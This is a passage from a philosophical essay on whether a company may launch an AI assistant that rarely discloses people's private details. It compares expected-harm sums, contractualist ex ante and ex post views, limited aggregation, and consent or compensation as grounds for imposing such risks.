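| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
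| Expected disclosures per year | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm (units) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that anybody is exposed this year | Practically certain | 1 in a million |
| Number exposed in a bad year | About 130 | 100 million |

Expected harm is the same for both versions because it adds up one term per person, 1/1,000,000 × 1,000, whether or not the failures happen together. A pilot doesn't help with the database either, because a year with 375,000 users tests the one database for only a year. By the same rule of 3/n, confirming a risk of one in a million would take three million years. The company would have to argue from the design of its security instead.

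Most real products combine the two types. Even errors on separate errands aren't fully independent when every copy runs the same model, because a bad update affects all of them. If such updates caused 1,000 disclosures in one year out of ten and none in the others, the average would still be 100 a year, but the chance of any disclosure in a given year would be 10 per cent.

A woman whose address is at risk has little reason to distinguish the two versions as a matter of rights. Her chance of a disclosure is one in a million either way, and the company owes its duty to her and not to the group. If her complaint is about the risk to herself, it is the same complaint against both versions.

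If the company launches the version with scattered failures, however, it knows that it will infringe about 100 people's rights each year, whereas it can expect to infringe nobody's if it launches the version with the database. Someone who thinks a duty forbids acts that are likely to infringe a right, and who looks at the company's conduct as a whole, would therefore forbid the version with scattered failures and allow the one with the database.

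But a rule that considered only the chance of *any* infringement would reward companies for concentrating their risks. Suppose the chance of a leak rose to one in a thousand. The company could still expect to get through the year without infringing anyone's rights, and the risk would be well below a 5 per cent threshold, yet the expected number of disclosures would be 100,000. The rule would rank this above 100 scattered disclosures, which is absurd.

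The severity of each disclosure may also differ. A company could help 100 people a year to move house, but it couldn't help 100 million. But a stranger who receives one address in a message may already be on his way there, while an address in a list of 100 million attracts less attention. An assessor can give the two kinds of disclosure different severities, but nothing in the calculation shows that this is necessary.

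Each person who bears the risk needs to know her own chance of a disclosure. A regulator also needs to know the chance that any disclosure happens and how many people it would affect. Expected harm is the product of these last two figures, so a regulator who is given only the product cannot recover either one.

### Does the assistant choose for its user or its designer?

The difference between one errand and 40 billion also affects how an AI system should make decisions. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses systems that make risky choices but aren't morally responsible for them, such as self-driving cars. These systems act as proxies for people, and the *moral proxy problem* is deciding which people. A system might act for its user, or for the kind of person who used to make the decision. Or it might act for someone who controls many copies at once, such as its designer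 or a regulator.

Thoma shows with two examples that the answer can change what the system should do. In one, an artificial rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has a 50 per cent chance of saving three at the second. In the other, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills both people in another car.

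A risk-neutral system chooses the option with the best average result, so it changes lanes to try to save the three. Thoma thinks many people would do the opposite, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They would be risk-averse, accepting a worse average to avoid the worst outcome. Condemning them is especially hard if the chance of saving the three is only 34 per cent, which still gives a slightly higher average than saving one.

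Now suppose a designer must decide in advance what to do in 100 such rescues and 100,000 such lane changes. The designer makes the same choice each time, and the outcomes are independent.

| | Risk-averse choice | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|
| One rescue | Saves one person | 50 per cent chance of saving three |
| 100 rescues | Save 100 people | Save 150 on average, with about a 0.04 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100 |
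| One driving decision | 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person | 0.1 per cent chance of killing two |
| 100,000 driving decisions | Kill 300 people on average | Kill 200 on average, with about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250 |

The cautious choice is now almost certain to lead to more deaths, and Thoma concludes that a designer should make the system risk-neutral. Neither the user nor the designer is inconsistent, because they face different decisions, but a single system can't follow both.

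Thoma sees problems whether the system acts for its designer or for its user. If it acts for its designer, it will sometimes make choices that its user would reject on reflection, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make. If it acts for its user, the designer has to ignore the total number of deaths that the design will cause. Dividing the responsibility is also awkward, because a driver can fairly object to taking the blame for a choice that makes sense only when 100,000 cars are considered together.

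One argument for the user's side is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so each should be able to choose a setting. This works poorly for the assistant because a user who lets it send unchecked messages also puts his friends' addresses at risk, and 20 million non-users have no settings to change. Only someone at the designer's level, such as a regulator, could act for them.

### When repetition doesn't help

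Thoma's argument depends on the results being independent. Suppose all 100 rescue centres rely on the same map, and an error in it would make every attempt to save three people fail. If the chance of an error is 50 per cent, the risk-neutral policy saves either 300 people or nobody. The average is still 150, but repetition no longer makes a good total almost certain. The designer faces the original rescue centre's choice with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and it's no longer unreasonable to prefer saving 100 people for certain.

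The same applies to the database. Scattered disclosures average out at about 100 a year over many errands, but a leak that exposes everyone doesn't average out over any period that matters to the company. Thoma's argument therefore gives the designer no reason to be risk-neutral about such a leak.

Repetition also takes longer to help when the two policies save nearly the same number of people on average. If each risky rescue had a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, the risk-neutral policy would still have an almost 50 per cent chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one over 100 rescues. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 27,000 rescues.

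### Does the argument carry over to rights?

If the company must choose between two designs that differ only in how many scattered disclosures they cause, the one that causes fewer on average will almost certainly infringe fewer people's rights. A designer who preferred the other because each errand felt safer would be making a mistake.

But in the driving example every option puts someone's life at risk, and Thoma stipulates that all other morally relevant factors are equal and sets aside how fairly a system distributes risk. Rights often make those other factors unequal. Over 100,000 decisions, changing lanes saves about 300 pedestrians and kills about 200 people in other cars, most of whom would have been safe if the cars had stayed in lane. If steering towards them infringes a right that staying in lane does not, they still have a complaint even though fewer people die in total. The argument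 fits the rescue centre better, because the centre endangers nobody and only decides whom to help.

The assistant's case is different because the company could avoid every disclosure by not launching. Its choice is whether to accept any infringements for the sake of convenience. Fewer infringements are better than more, but that doesn't show that convenience can justify any of them.

The designer's perspective makes the launch harder to defend. A user who sends the assistant on an errand can say that the chance of a disclosure was remote, at one in 500 million. The company can't say this about the year as a whole, because it controls every copy and knows roughly how many people it will expose. It can still say that it doesn't know who they will be, and that each of them faced only a tiny risk. Whether that is enough depends on whether 80 million small conveniences can be added together and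 weighed against 100 disclosures.

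## When may the claims of many people be added together?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones, who works in the transmitter room of a television station, has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, thinks the station clearly has to interrupt the match, and few people would disagree, however many viewers there are.

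Comparing totals gives the opposite answer. Suppose the shocks are 100,000 times as bad for Jones as missing fifteen minutes is for a viewer, the same ratio as between the harm of one disclosure and a user's yearly benefit from the assistant. With ten million viewers, the total loss from rescuing Jones is a hundred times that from leaving him on the floor.

Philosophers usually explain the mistake by appealing to the separateness of persons, which Nozick also used to defend side constraints. Each of the ten million viewers misses only fifteen minutes of football, and nobody misses the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's version, in which two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x but nobody feels 2x.

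### Justifying an act to each person

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, replaces the total with comparisons between individuals. An act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on personal grounds, such as how it would burden them, and they can't combine their objections. Rejecting a principle because it burdens you is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Jones has a stronger objection to staying on the floor than any single viewer has to missing part of the match, so the station must help him.

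Measuring a person's complaint is simple when everyone knows what will happen, but contractualists disagree about how to do it when the outcome is uncertain. On the *ex ante* ("beforehand") view, a complaint depends on a person's prospects before the act, so an unlikely harm gives only a weak complaint. On the *ex post* ("afterwards") view, it depends on what someone ends up suffering.

| | Complaint against launching the assistant | Complaint against not launching |
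|---|---|---|
| Each user, ex ante | None | 0.009 |
| Each non-user, ex ante | 0.001 | None |
| Someone whose information it reveals, ex post | About 1,000 | None |
| Any other user, ex post | None | 0.01 |

Ex ante, each user gains 0.01 units from a year's use and has an expected loss of 0.001, for an expected net gain of 0.009. Each non-user bears the same risk without the benefit. But a non-user's complaint against launching is weaker than a user's complaint against not launching, so the company may launch. Ex post, the roughly 100 people whose information the assistant reveals have by far the strongest complaints, so the company must not launch.

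The ex ante view and the assessor's sum give different results in the earlier variation, where each non-user's risk rises to thirty in a million. The assistant is still acceptable under the sum but not under the ex ante view, because each non-user now has a complaint of 0.03 units, more than three times what any user would lose without the assistant.

Refusing to add complaints can also work against the non-users. Suppose the assistant had only one user but still exposed 20 million non-users to the original risk. The company should then expect 20 disclosures a year. The single user's 0.009 units still exceed any one non-user's 0.001, so the ex ante view, taken strictly, permits the launch.

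The ex post view has the opposite fault. It forbids even a popular email service if each user gains only a little, since some private message will eventually go astray. Some contractualists reply that people on both sides often have a lot to lose. For example, a paralysed woman might depend on the assistant so much that she would be 2,000 units worse off without it. Her complaint would then be the strongest, though it might justify offering the assistant only to people in her position.

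### Frick's three vaccines

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there are three possible vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, independently of the others.
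- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name because of their genes.

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. The ex ante view gives this order, because a 0.1 per cent risk of death is a weaker complaint than a paralysed leg, and certain death is a stronger one. But Vaccine 2 will almost certainly kill some child, and on the ex post view that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a leg. The doctors would therefore have to choose Vaccine 1, which paralyses a million legs.

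Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. A doctor treating only Ann should choose Vaccine 2. A second child with the same prospects doesn't compete with Ann, and neither does a third, so the doctor has no reason to change the decision as the number of children grows to a million.

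This argument works for the assistant's users because the launch is a good bet for each of them individually, so their claims don't need to be added together. But the company can't use it to justify the launch to non-users, who gain nothing from being exposed to the risk.

Ex ante reasoning also seems to permit some terrible policies. Scanlon originally rejected it because of rules such as choosing a few people at random for painful medical experiments against their will. Before the draw, such a rule might be in everyone's interest, since each person's risk would be small and the medical benefits could be large. Frick answers with a *decomposition test*, summarised in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). The test requires each voluntary act in a multi-stage policy to be justifiable to every person at the time someone performs it. After the draw, the researchers would have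 to justify the experiments to the people they were about to hurt.

The assistant normally passes this test, because nobody at the company ever decides to reveal a particular address. It would fail if the company picked 100 people at random each year and sent their addresses to strangers as an experiment, even though everyone's yearly risk would still be one in a million. It would also fail if engineers released an update after noticing that it would reveal a particular woman's address.

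Frick accepts that the ex ante view alone sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a mining company can either rescue Gareth, who is trapped, or spend the money on safety and cut a million other miners' risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save about 20,000 lives. No other miner's complaint is as strong as Gareth's, so the ex ante view favours rescuing him. Frick says that other moral reasons, such as the effect on people's well-being, must decide such cases. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could also appeal to other moral reasons, and that a theory which relies on them this heavily has little value.

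### Does it matter that nobody knows who?

Rüger's main objection uses a variant of Vaccine 3 in which doctors have tested the children and found 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, as with Vaccine 2, so Frick has to allow the vaccine. Rüger can't see why losing a list should make the vaccine permissible, since the vaccine and the children are the same as before.

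Another of Rüger's cases shows the problem more clearly. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will fire either at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but splinter, disfiguring the hostages and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. You must choose which, or he will kill everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should protect her. But if the boxes are opaque and any hostage might be in the last one, the expected value of each hostage's life is 9.62 if he fires at the last box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so the ex ante view requires you to let the person in the last box die.

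Rüger thinks this brings back the adding up of claims that contractualists wanted to avoid. With 20 hostages instead of 26, protecting the last box would have the better expected value, although the harm to each person would be the same.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that people should decide as they would with full information. Steuwer explains this type of argument with a guardian who looks after several people and knows that a policy will harm one of them. The guardian would object on that person's behalf if they knew who it was, and the objection still holds when they don't. By this reasoning, the company can't justify the launch by saying it is a good bet for every user, because it knows that about 80 of them would object if they knew how the year would turn out.

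Michael Otsuka imagines a government that can save millions of people from a comet in either of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The second will release dust over California that will kill the one person among 40 million with a certain genetic predisposition. Each Californian's risk is tiny, so on Frick's view Bob has the strongest complaint. Otsuka objects that the tiny complaints add up to a harm that a real person will suffer, whereas nobody in the transmitter-room case suffers the viewers' total.

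The assistant's case has the same asymmetry, because a real person suffers each disclosure but no single person enjoys the users' combined convenience. Otsuka's argument therefore supports adding up the risks but not the conveniences.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks who has this strong complaint before chance has determined who will be harmed. If the company exposed only one non-user to a one-in-a-million risk, she could hardly insist that everyone else go without the assistant. It is hard to see why her complaint should become stronger when other people face the same risk. The same is true of each of the 100 million people, so nobody has the strong complaint.

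The ex post view can also make the verdict depend on how many people one decision covers. When it isn't certain that anyone will suffer a harm, defenders of the view need to discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off, and an obvious way is to multiply it by the chance that anyone suffers the harm. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a remedy that carries a one-in-40-million risk of death for each person. Across the state, the chance that somebody dies is 63 per cent. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, it is just over 1 per cent. The view might therefore allow every county to use the remedy but forbid the state to use it.

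Suppose the company launches the assistant separately to 20 million groups, each with four users and one non-user. The chance of a disclosure in each group is five in a million, so the discounted complaint is 0.005 units, less than the 0.01 a user would lose without the assistant. The company is therefore permitted to make each of the 20 million launches, but not to launch the assistant once to the same 100 million people.

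### Doomed or unlucky

Steuwer's view lies between Frick's and Otsuka's. It depends on whether a probability reflects only what people don't know or describes real chance in the world. In the dust case, the Californian with the predisposition is certain to die, though the government doesn't know who it is. Steuwer calls such a victim doomed. If the dust were replaced with a giant roulette wheel in the sky that dropped a ball on one Californian truly at random, nobody would face more than a one-in-40-million risk before the spin, so the victim would be only unlucky. Steuwer would let the government spin the wheel to save Bob's leg, but not release the dust.

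A wartime story, which may not be true, supports the distinction. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, the other half would have been safe, and the death rate would have fallen from 75 per cent to 50. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks this was right, even if no pilot would have known whether his plane was doomed.

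For the assistant, the distinction depends on how a disclosure happens. Suppose 100 people's details are stored in a format that the software always misreads, so it is certain to reveal their addresses this year. They are doomed, and Steuwer's view forbids the launch even if the company can't identify them. If disclosures instead depend on chance events after the launch, everyone's complaint is as weak as on Frick's view.

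Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which suggests the second description. But a computer's random numbers often come from a fixed procedure, and someone who knew its starting point could predict them. Rüger doubts that real chance exists and thinks a moral theory that depends on it is less attractive. Steuwer replies that people often know which type of case theirs resembles. That may give the company a reason to look for faults that always affect the same people, but it isn't enough to classify every disclosure.

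### Counting both the risk and the harm

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but allows people to complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they were exposed to. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can complain only about the risk. If it fires, you have both complaints, and they can be added together because they belong to the same person.

In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg can complain about the paralysis and about having been certain to suffer it. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can complain about dying and about having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of death. If the risk each child faced counts heavily enough, the first child has the stronger complaint, and the doctors may choose Vaccine 2.

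Suppose an assessor measures the strength of a complaint by adding the person's actual loss to their expected loss multiplied by some weight. On Ann's scale, the first child is certain to lose 2, while the second has an expected loss of 0.01 but actually loses 10. The first child's complaint is stronger once the weight is just over 4. With the assistant, a user who goes without it is certain to lose 0.01, while the woman whose address it reveals has an expected loss of 0.001 but actually loses 1,000. The weight would have to be about 111,000 to justify the launch. An assessor can therefore give risk enough weight to permit a risky vaccine without having to permit a risky convenience such as the assistant.

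Suikkanen points out that the strength of risk-based complaints can be adjusted, so some version of the theory will match the right verdicts in such cases, whatever they are. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but, as with consequentialising, an assessor must already know the right verdict to choose the strength.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, considers a different uncertainty, about whether there is anyone to complain. Suppose you must either aim a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person and pull the trigger, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska argues that ex post contractualists should destroy the box, because if you fire the gun and the box turns out to be empty, you have endangered a person without protecting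 anyone.

The 100 million people in the assistant's case all exist, so this argument gives the company no reason to discount any of their complaints. The argument might matter when the company has to choose between protecting a person it knows is real and protecting an old contact entry that may belong to nobody. But the same reasoning seems to favour destroying a box that might contain a hundred people. Zameska treats this as a general problem with contractualism's refusal to add complaints, and it is a serious one for a theory that people want to apply to products with millions of users.

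### Lives, legs and headaches

Most people think it is better to save a hundred lives than one, and perhaps better to save a great many people's legs than one life, but they don't think any number of headaches could outweigh a life. *Limited aggregation* is the view that claims may be added together only if they are serious enough compared with competing claims.

Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, adapts a test from Voorhoeve for "serious enough". A smaller loss counts against a larger one unless a person would have a duty to bear it to spare a stranger the larger one. You would have to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches don't count against a life, but losing your legs does, because you wouldn't have to give them up. By this test, a user would presumably have to give up a year's use of the assistant to stop it from sending a particular woman's address to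 a stranger. If the company knew that the launch would expose her, the benefit to users couldn't justify it, however many users there were.

Extending the view to risk is harder. Lazar sets four conditions:

- Many small risks can outweigh one large risk of a comparable harm.
- No number of trivial harms can outweigh a high enough risk of a grave harm to one person.
- Trivial harms can outweigh a low enough risk of a grave harm.
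- They can sometimes still do so when the low risks accumulate until somebody is very likely to suffer the harm.

The last condition is there because people drive to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, although enough such trips will eventually kill someone.

Ordinary expected value doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose you can treat either Xavier, who has a 99 per cent chance of a fatal illness, or a billion people who have a 10 per cent chance of all getting a headache. Saving a life is worth 1,000,000 and preventing a headache is worth 1, but preventing headaches is worth nothing if Xavier is ill. Treating Xavier then has an expected value of 990,000. Treating the others has an expected value of 1,000,000, because there is a one in a thousand chance that they would get headaches and Xavier isn't ill, and treating them would then be worth a billion. Expected value therefore favours treating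 the headaches, even though Xavier is almost certainly dying. Lazar mentions limiting the values or using lexical priority as possible repairs. These resemble the rules that Lee-Stronach examined, but Lazar looks for a different solution.

A purely ex ante version would protect Xavier from a 50 per cent risk of death, however many other people each faced a risk of one in ten million. A purely ex post version would forbid the trips to the shop. Lazar therefore combines the two. He compares the *risk* to each individual with the *outcomes* that everyone on the other side can expect. If the individual would have a duty to bear the risk to bring about those outcomes, they have no claim against it.

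To apply this to the assistant, suppose that a loss is irrelevant if another is at least 100 times as large. A non-user's expected loss of 0.001 is smaller than a user's gain of 0.01, so the users' gains are relevant and may be added up. Their total of 800,000 units far exceeds 0.001, so the non-user would have to accept the risk and has no claim. But the users have no claim either, because each would have to give up 0.009 units to prevent 20 expected disclosures among non-users. Since neither side has a claim, Lazar's theory allows the company to choose the option with the best expected result, so the assistant passes, as it did in the original assessment.

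This changes if any individual faces a high risk. Under the same assumption, someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of a disclosure has an expected loss of 1 unit, which is 100 times a user's gain. The users' gains are then irrelevant, so no number of them can justify exposing her. Lazar's theory still adds claims together, but it limits the risk to each person.

Lazar made the fourth condition a requirement from the start, so the theory's approval of products like the assistant is weak evidence that they are permissible. He argues separately that claims depend partly on what people know. A phone call to the right person in Brazil could probably prevent a murder today, but you wrong nobody by not making it, because you don't know whom to call. The analogy is imperfect because the company would be creating the danger itself.

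### One named woman and a hundred strangers

Under Lazar's theory, no number of conveniences can outweigh the harm to one known woman, but the same conveniences can outweigh disclosures affecting 100 unknown people. Joe Horton thinks results like this refute a theory by showing that it leads to absurdity. As Francis reports the argument, it would be bizarre to give a named person's life absolute priority over trivial harms while letting those same harms outweigh the deaths of people nobody can name. It would also undermine the intuition that made limited aggregation attractive.

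Francis replies that people do see a difference. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, by one estimate. In-flight entertainment systems account for perhaps 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems kills about 100 to 330 people a year. It is far from obvious that airlines should do without them. If making them instead leaked a chemical sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would be much stronger.

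This shows that the intuition exists, but it could have other explanations. Pollution deaths have many contributing causes, and nobody can trace one to a seat-back screen. A disclosure by the assistant comes from one company's product, and the woman can show the message. People might therefore be less tolerant of 100 disclosures than of 100 pollution deaths that they never connect with a product.

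Francis also argues that small risks to many people can outweigh certain harm to a few. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, and 100 Texans are certain to die. You can either remove the risk or save the Texans. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is tiny and probably no New Yorkers will die.

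The argument against this verdict has two steps. First, if a lottery will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and you can either stop it or save one Californian, surely you should stop the lottery. So a one-in-10,000 risk of death must be relevant even when it competes with certain death. Second, whether a person's claim is relevant shouldn't depend on how many others are on her side. Each New Yorker's risk is the same whether the deaths would come separately or all at once, so the claims must be relevant in the original case too.

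To make this consistent, Francis separates two kinds of strength that philosophers usually treat as one. The full size of the possible harm determines whether a claim stays relevant, while the expected loss determines whether that claim can make others irrelevant. A tiny risk of death therefore always counts when weighed against a certain death, but it can't make headaches irrelevant.

Suppose the assistant's engineers have time for only one repair. They can protect five known people whose addresses will otherwise certainly leak, or halve the risk to all 100 million, which would prevent about 50 disclosures. The usual ex ante view implies that they should protect the five, while Francis's view implies that they should reduce the risk to the 100 million, even if the 50 were an average produced by a tiny chance of one enormous leak. But when the risk of disclosure is weighed against users'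 convenience, Francis's view gives the non-users little protection. Their expected losses are too small to make the users' claims irrelevant, so the company launches because the users' 720,000 units outweigh the non-users' 20,000.

### Verdicts on the launch

The last column of the table returns to the variation in which each non-user's risk is thirty in a million.

| View | Users | Non-users | May the company launch? | And at the higher risk? |
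|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding everything up | Gain 720,000 in total | Lose 20,000 in total | Yes | Yes |
| Frick's ex ante view | No complaint | A complaint of 0.001 each, weaker than a user's 0.009 | Yes | No |
| Ex post view, with or without Zameska's distinction | About 80 have a strong complaint | About 20 have a strong complaint | No | No |
| Steuwer | No complaint unless doomed | A weak complaint unless doomed | Only if nobody is doomed | No |
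| Suikkanen | About 80 can complain of harm and risk | About 20 can complain of harm and risk | Only if risk counts about 111,000 times as much as harm | No |
| Lazar | No claim | No claim | Yes | Yes |
| Francis | Claims worth 720,000 | Claims worth 20,000 | Yes | Yes |

Frick, Lazar and Francis all permit the original launch, but they set very different limits on the risk to non-users. Frick's view forbids the launch once that risk passes nine in a million, because a non-user then stands to lose more than any user stands to gain. Lazar and Francis allow the users' gains to be combined, so under the same assumptions they permit the launch up to 36 in a million, the same limit that the assessor's sum gives.

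## Can consent or compensation make the risk permissible?

Each of these views determines how much the claims of 100 million people count without their input. But a right-holder can waive a claim by consenting, so if everyone the assistant exposes to the risk had agreed to it, the company wouldn't need to show that users' convenience outweighs those claims.

McCarthy treats it as a general feature of rights that if you have a right that others not do something to you, they may do it if you consent. Even when a large enough benefit would justify infringing a right without consent, he thinks that whoever is about to infringe it should normally ask first, though they may sometimes go ahead despite a refusal.

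### What valid consent needs

The usual model for consent comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human subjects, made voluntary consent essential in medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats information and voluntariness as separate requirements of consent. Someone who consents to a risk therefore needs to know what could happen and roughly how likely it is, and she must be able to refuse without a serious loss. Her consent also covers only what she agreed to.

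*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes janitors in San Francisco whose employers didn't tell them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the offices they were cleaning in March 2020. A janitor in a similar situation said she would have skipped her shift if she had known, so she didn't consent to the risk by going to work. Other janitors did know, but they had no real alternative and kept working because they were afraid of losing their jobs.

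Consent to one action by an AI agent does not automatically cover others. When the Toronto man let his agent sell a keyboard, he did not thereby agree to let it give the buyer his home address.

### Do the terms of service count?

Suppose each of the assistant's 80 million users ticks a box to accept terms saying that the assistant "may occasionally share information in error". That statement would be true whether the risk was one in a million or one in a hundred, so a user who reads it still doesn't know how much risk she is accepting.

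The company could add the figure, but a figure is only as good as the evidence for it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is a thousand times higher than the company says. Her overall estimate is then

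(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11 in a million

which gives an expected loss of 0.011 units, slightly more than the 0.01 she gains from a year's use. A little reasonable doubt is enough to turn a good bet into a bad one, so she also needs to know how the company arrived at its figure.

Most users have an alternative, since they can keep writing their own emails. Someone whose employer arranges all its shifts through the assistant, or who can only apply for benefits through the city council's version, has no such alternative. Maheshwari and Nyholm make a similar point about a swimming coach, who exposes a learner to some danger but has no troubling power over her if she can easily find another coach.

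The scope of consent causes the most trouble over time. A patient who accepts a small risk of nerve damage from a careful operation can still complain if the surgeon was drunk. Likewise, a user who accepts the risk that remains after reasonable precautions hasn't accepted the results of carelessness or later increases in the risk. If an update raises the risk from one in a million to thirty in a million, her expected loss is three times her benefit, and she can't learn that from a clause allowing the company to "change the service at any time."

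Many users could therefore waive their claims against a known and stable risk by reading and accepting clear terms, but they waive much less by ticking an ordinary consent box.

### The people who never signed up

The 20 million non-users haven't accepted the company's terms of service. The company owes a duty to each of them separately, so a user can't waive a friend's claim by sharing a contact list. The friend agreed to let the user have her address, and perhaps to let the user keep it in a phone, but not to let a company's software decide when to mention it.

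McCarthy excuses people from asking for consent when asking would be unduly onerous. With risks it often is, because nobody knows who will be exposed or because too many people will be. Neither reason applies very well to the company, which already holds the non-users' email addresses and could send 20 million messages cheaply. But most people wouldn't answer, and the company couldn't count their silence as consent.

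The company could also respect many of the refusals by making the assistant ignore the contact details of anyone who said no. That would take some work, since the same details may appear in other people's messages, but one person's refusal wouldn't stop the whole launch.

Many risks can't be divided up like this. A company that tests self-driving cars in a town can't exempt one pedestrian from the risk without stopping the tests, so requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto over the whole project. Suppose the assistant's risk were indivisible too, and each non-user had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 million would agree would be e^−20, or about one in 500 million, so requiring universal consent would bring back the paralysis problem.

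Hansson (2006) concludes in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that informed consent is the wrong concept for decisions that affect people as a group. A patient decides about her own treatment, but residents near a planned factory can't each decide whether it gets built. If they can't opt out, Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call what they give informed consent.

### Substitutes for asking

*Hypothetical consent* depends on what people would agree to if asked. It is a natural way to justify treating an unconscious patient. Most of the assistant's users would probably agree to the risk, because each can expect to gain 0.009 units overall. A non-user thinking only of her own interests would not, because she bears a risk and gets nothing in return.

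Contractualists ask a less demanding question: whether she could *reasonably reject* a principle that permits the launch. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that they consider standpoints, meaning the reasons that people in certain circumstances normally have, rather than consulting actual people. The result then depends on how finely an assessor divides the circumstances. The average non-user has an expected loss of 0.001 units. But if a disclosure would be a hundred times as bad for women hiding from violent men, each of them has an expected loss of 0.1. That is more than ten times what any user would lose without the assistant, so these women could reasonably reject a principle that the average non-user could not.

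Hypothetical consent also doesn't waive any rights. If someone would have sold her bicycle for a fair price, a stranger who leaves the money and rides off has still taken it without her consent. At most, hypothetical consent is evidence that an act treats people reasonably when nobody can ask them.

Under *democratic consent*, everyone can vote, but no individual can block the result. If all 100 million people voted in their own interests, the users would win by four to one. A right offers little protection from a majority that can waive it for everyone else. Voters can legitimately decide which risks companies may impose and under what rules, but their decision is not the same as a non-user giving up her claim.

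Hansson's own proposal is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but a *fair exchange* can override that right. In Maheshwari and Nyholm's summary, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers put one another in danger, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive.

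This proposal could justify exposing a non-user who relies on similar products. Suppose there are fifty such products, each of which puts her privacy at the same risk whether or not she uses it, for a total expected loss of 0.05 units a year. The system benefits her overall if she uses six of them and gains 0.01 units a year from each, but not if she uses only four. The proposal improves on requiring each product to benefit everyone it exposes, but somebody has to decide which products belong to the system. A company would like to include the whole digital economy, because then almost anyone who owns a phone would benefit overall and almost any new risk would be acceptable.

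| Basis | Who can refuse? | What does a refusal stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent to a divisible risk | Each person | The use of her own information |
| Individual consent to an indivisible risk | Each person | The whole launch |
| Hypothetical consent | Only an imagined reasonable person in each position | The whole launch |
| Democratic consent | A majority | The launch, or the rules that allow it |
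| Fair exchange | Anyone for whom the system is a bad deal | Her exposure, until the deal improves |

### Paying people for the risk

If the company can't get non-users' consent, it could offer them money. Nozick thought compensation could make some risky acts permissible. In his sense, a payment fully compensates someone if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act.

He also saw why compensation can't justify everything. If anyone may break your arm as long as they pay you in full, you will be afraid even though you expect the money, and if nobody breaks it, you get nothing for your fear. Full compensation also gives all the gains from the exchange to the person who acted without asking permission. A woman who sells her address can negotiate for a share of what it is worth to the buyer, but if the company reveals it first and compensates her later, she ends up only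 as well off as she was before.

According to Smith, Nozick suggested that people may impose the risks of mining and driving, but not those of low-risk Russian roulette, because mining and driving are valuable to society and a normal part of life. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if toasters were rare, and that playing roulette on people would be no better if it were an established custom. It would also be strange if a company gained the right to expose people to risk just because its assistant had grown to 80 million users and become a normal part of life.

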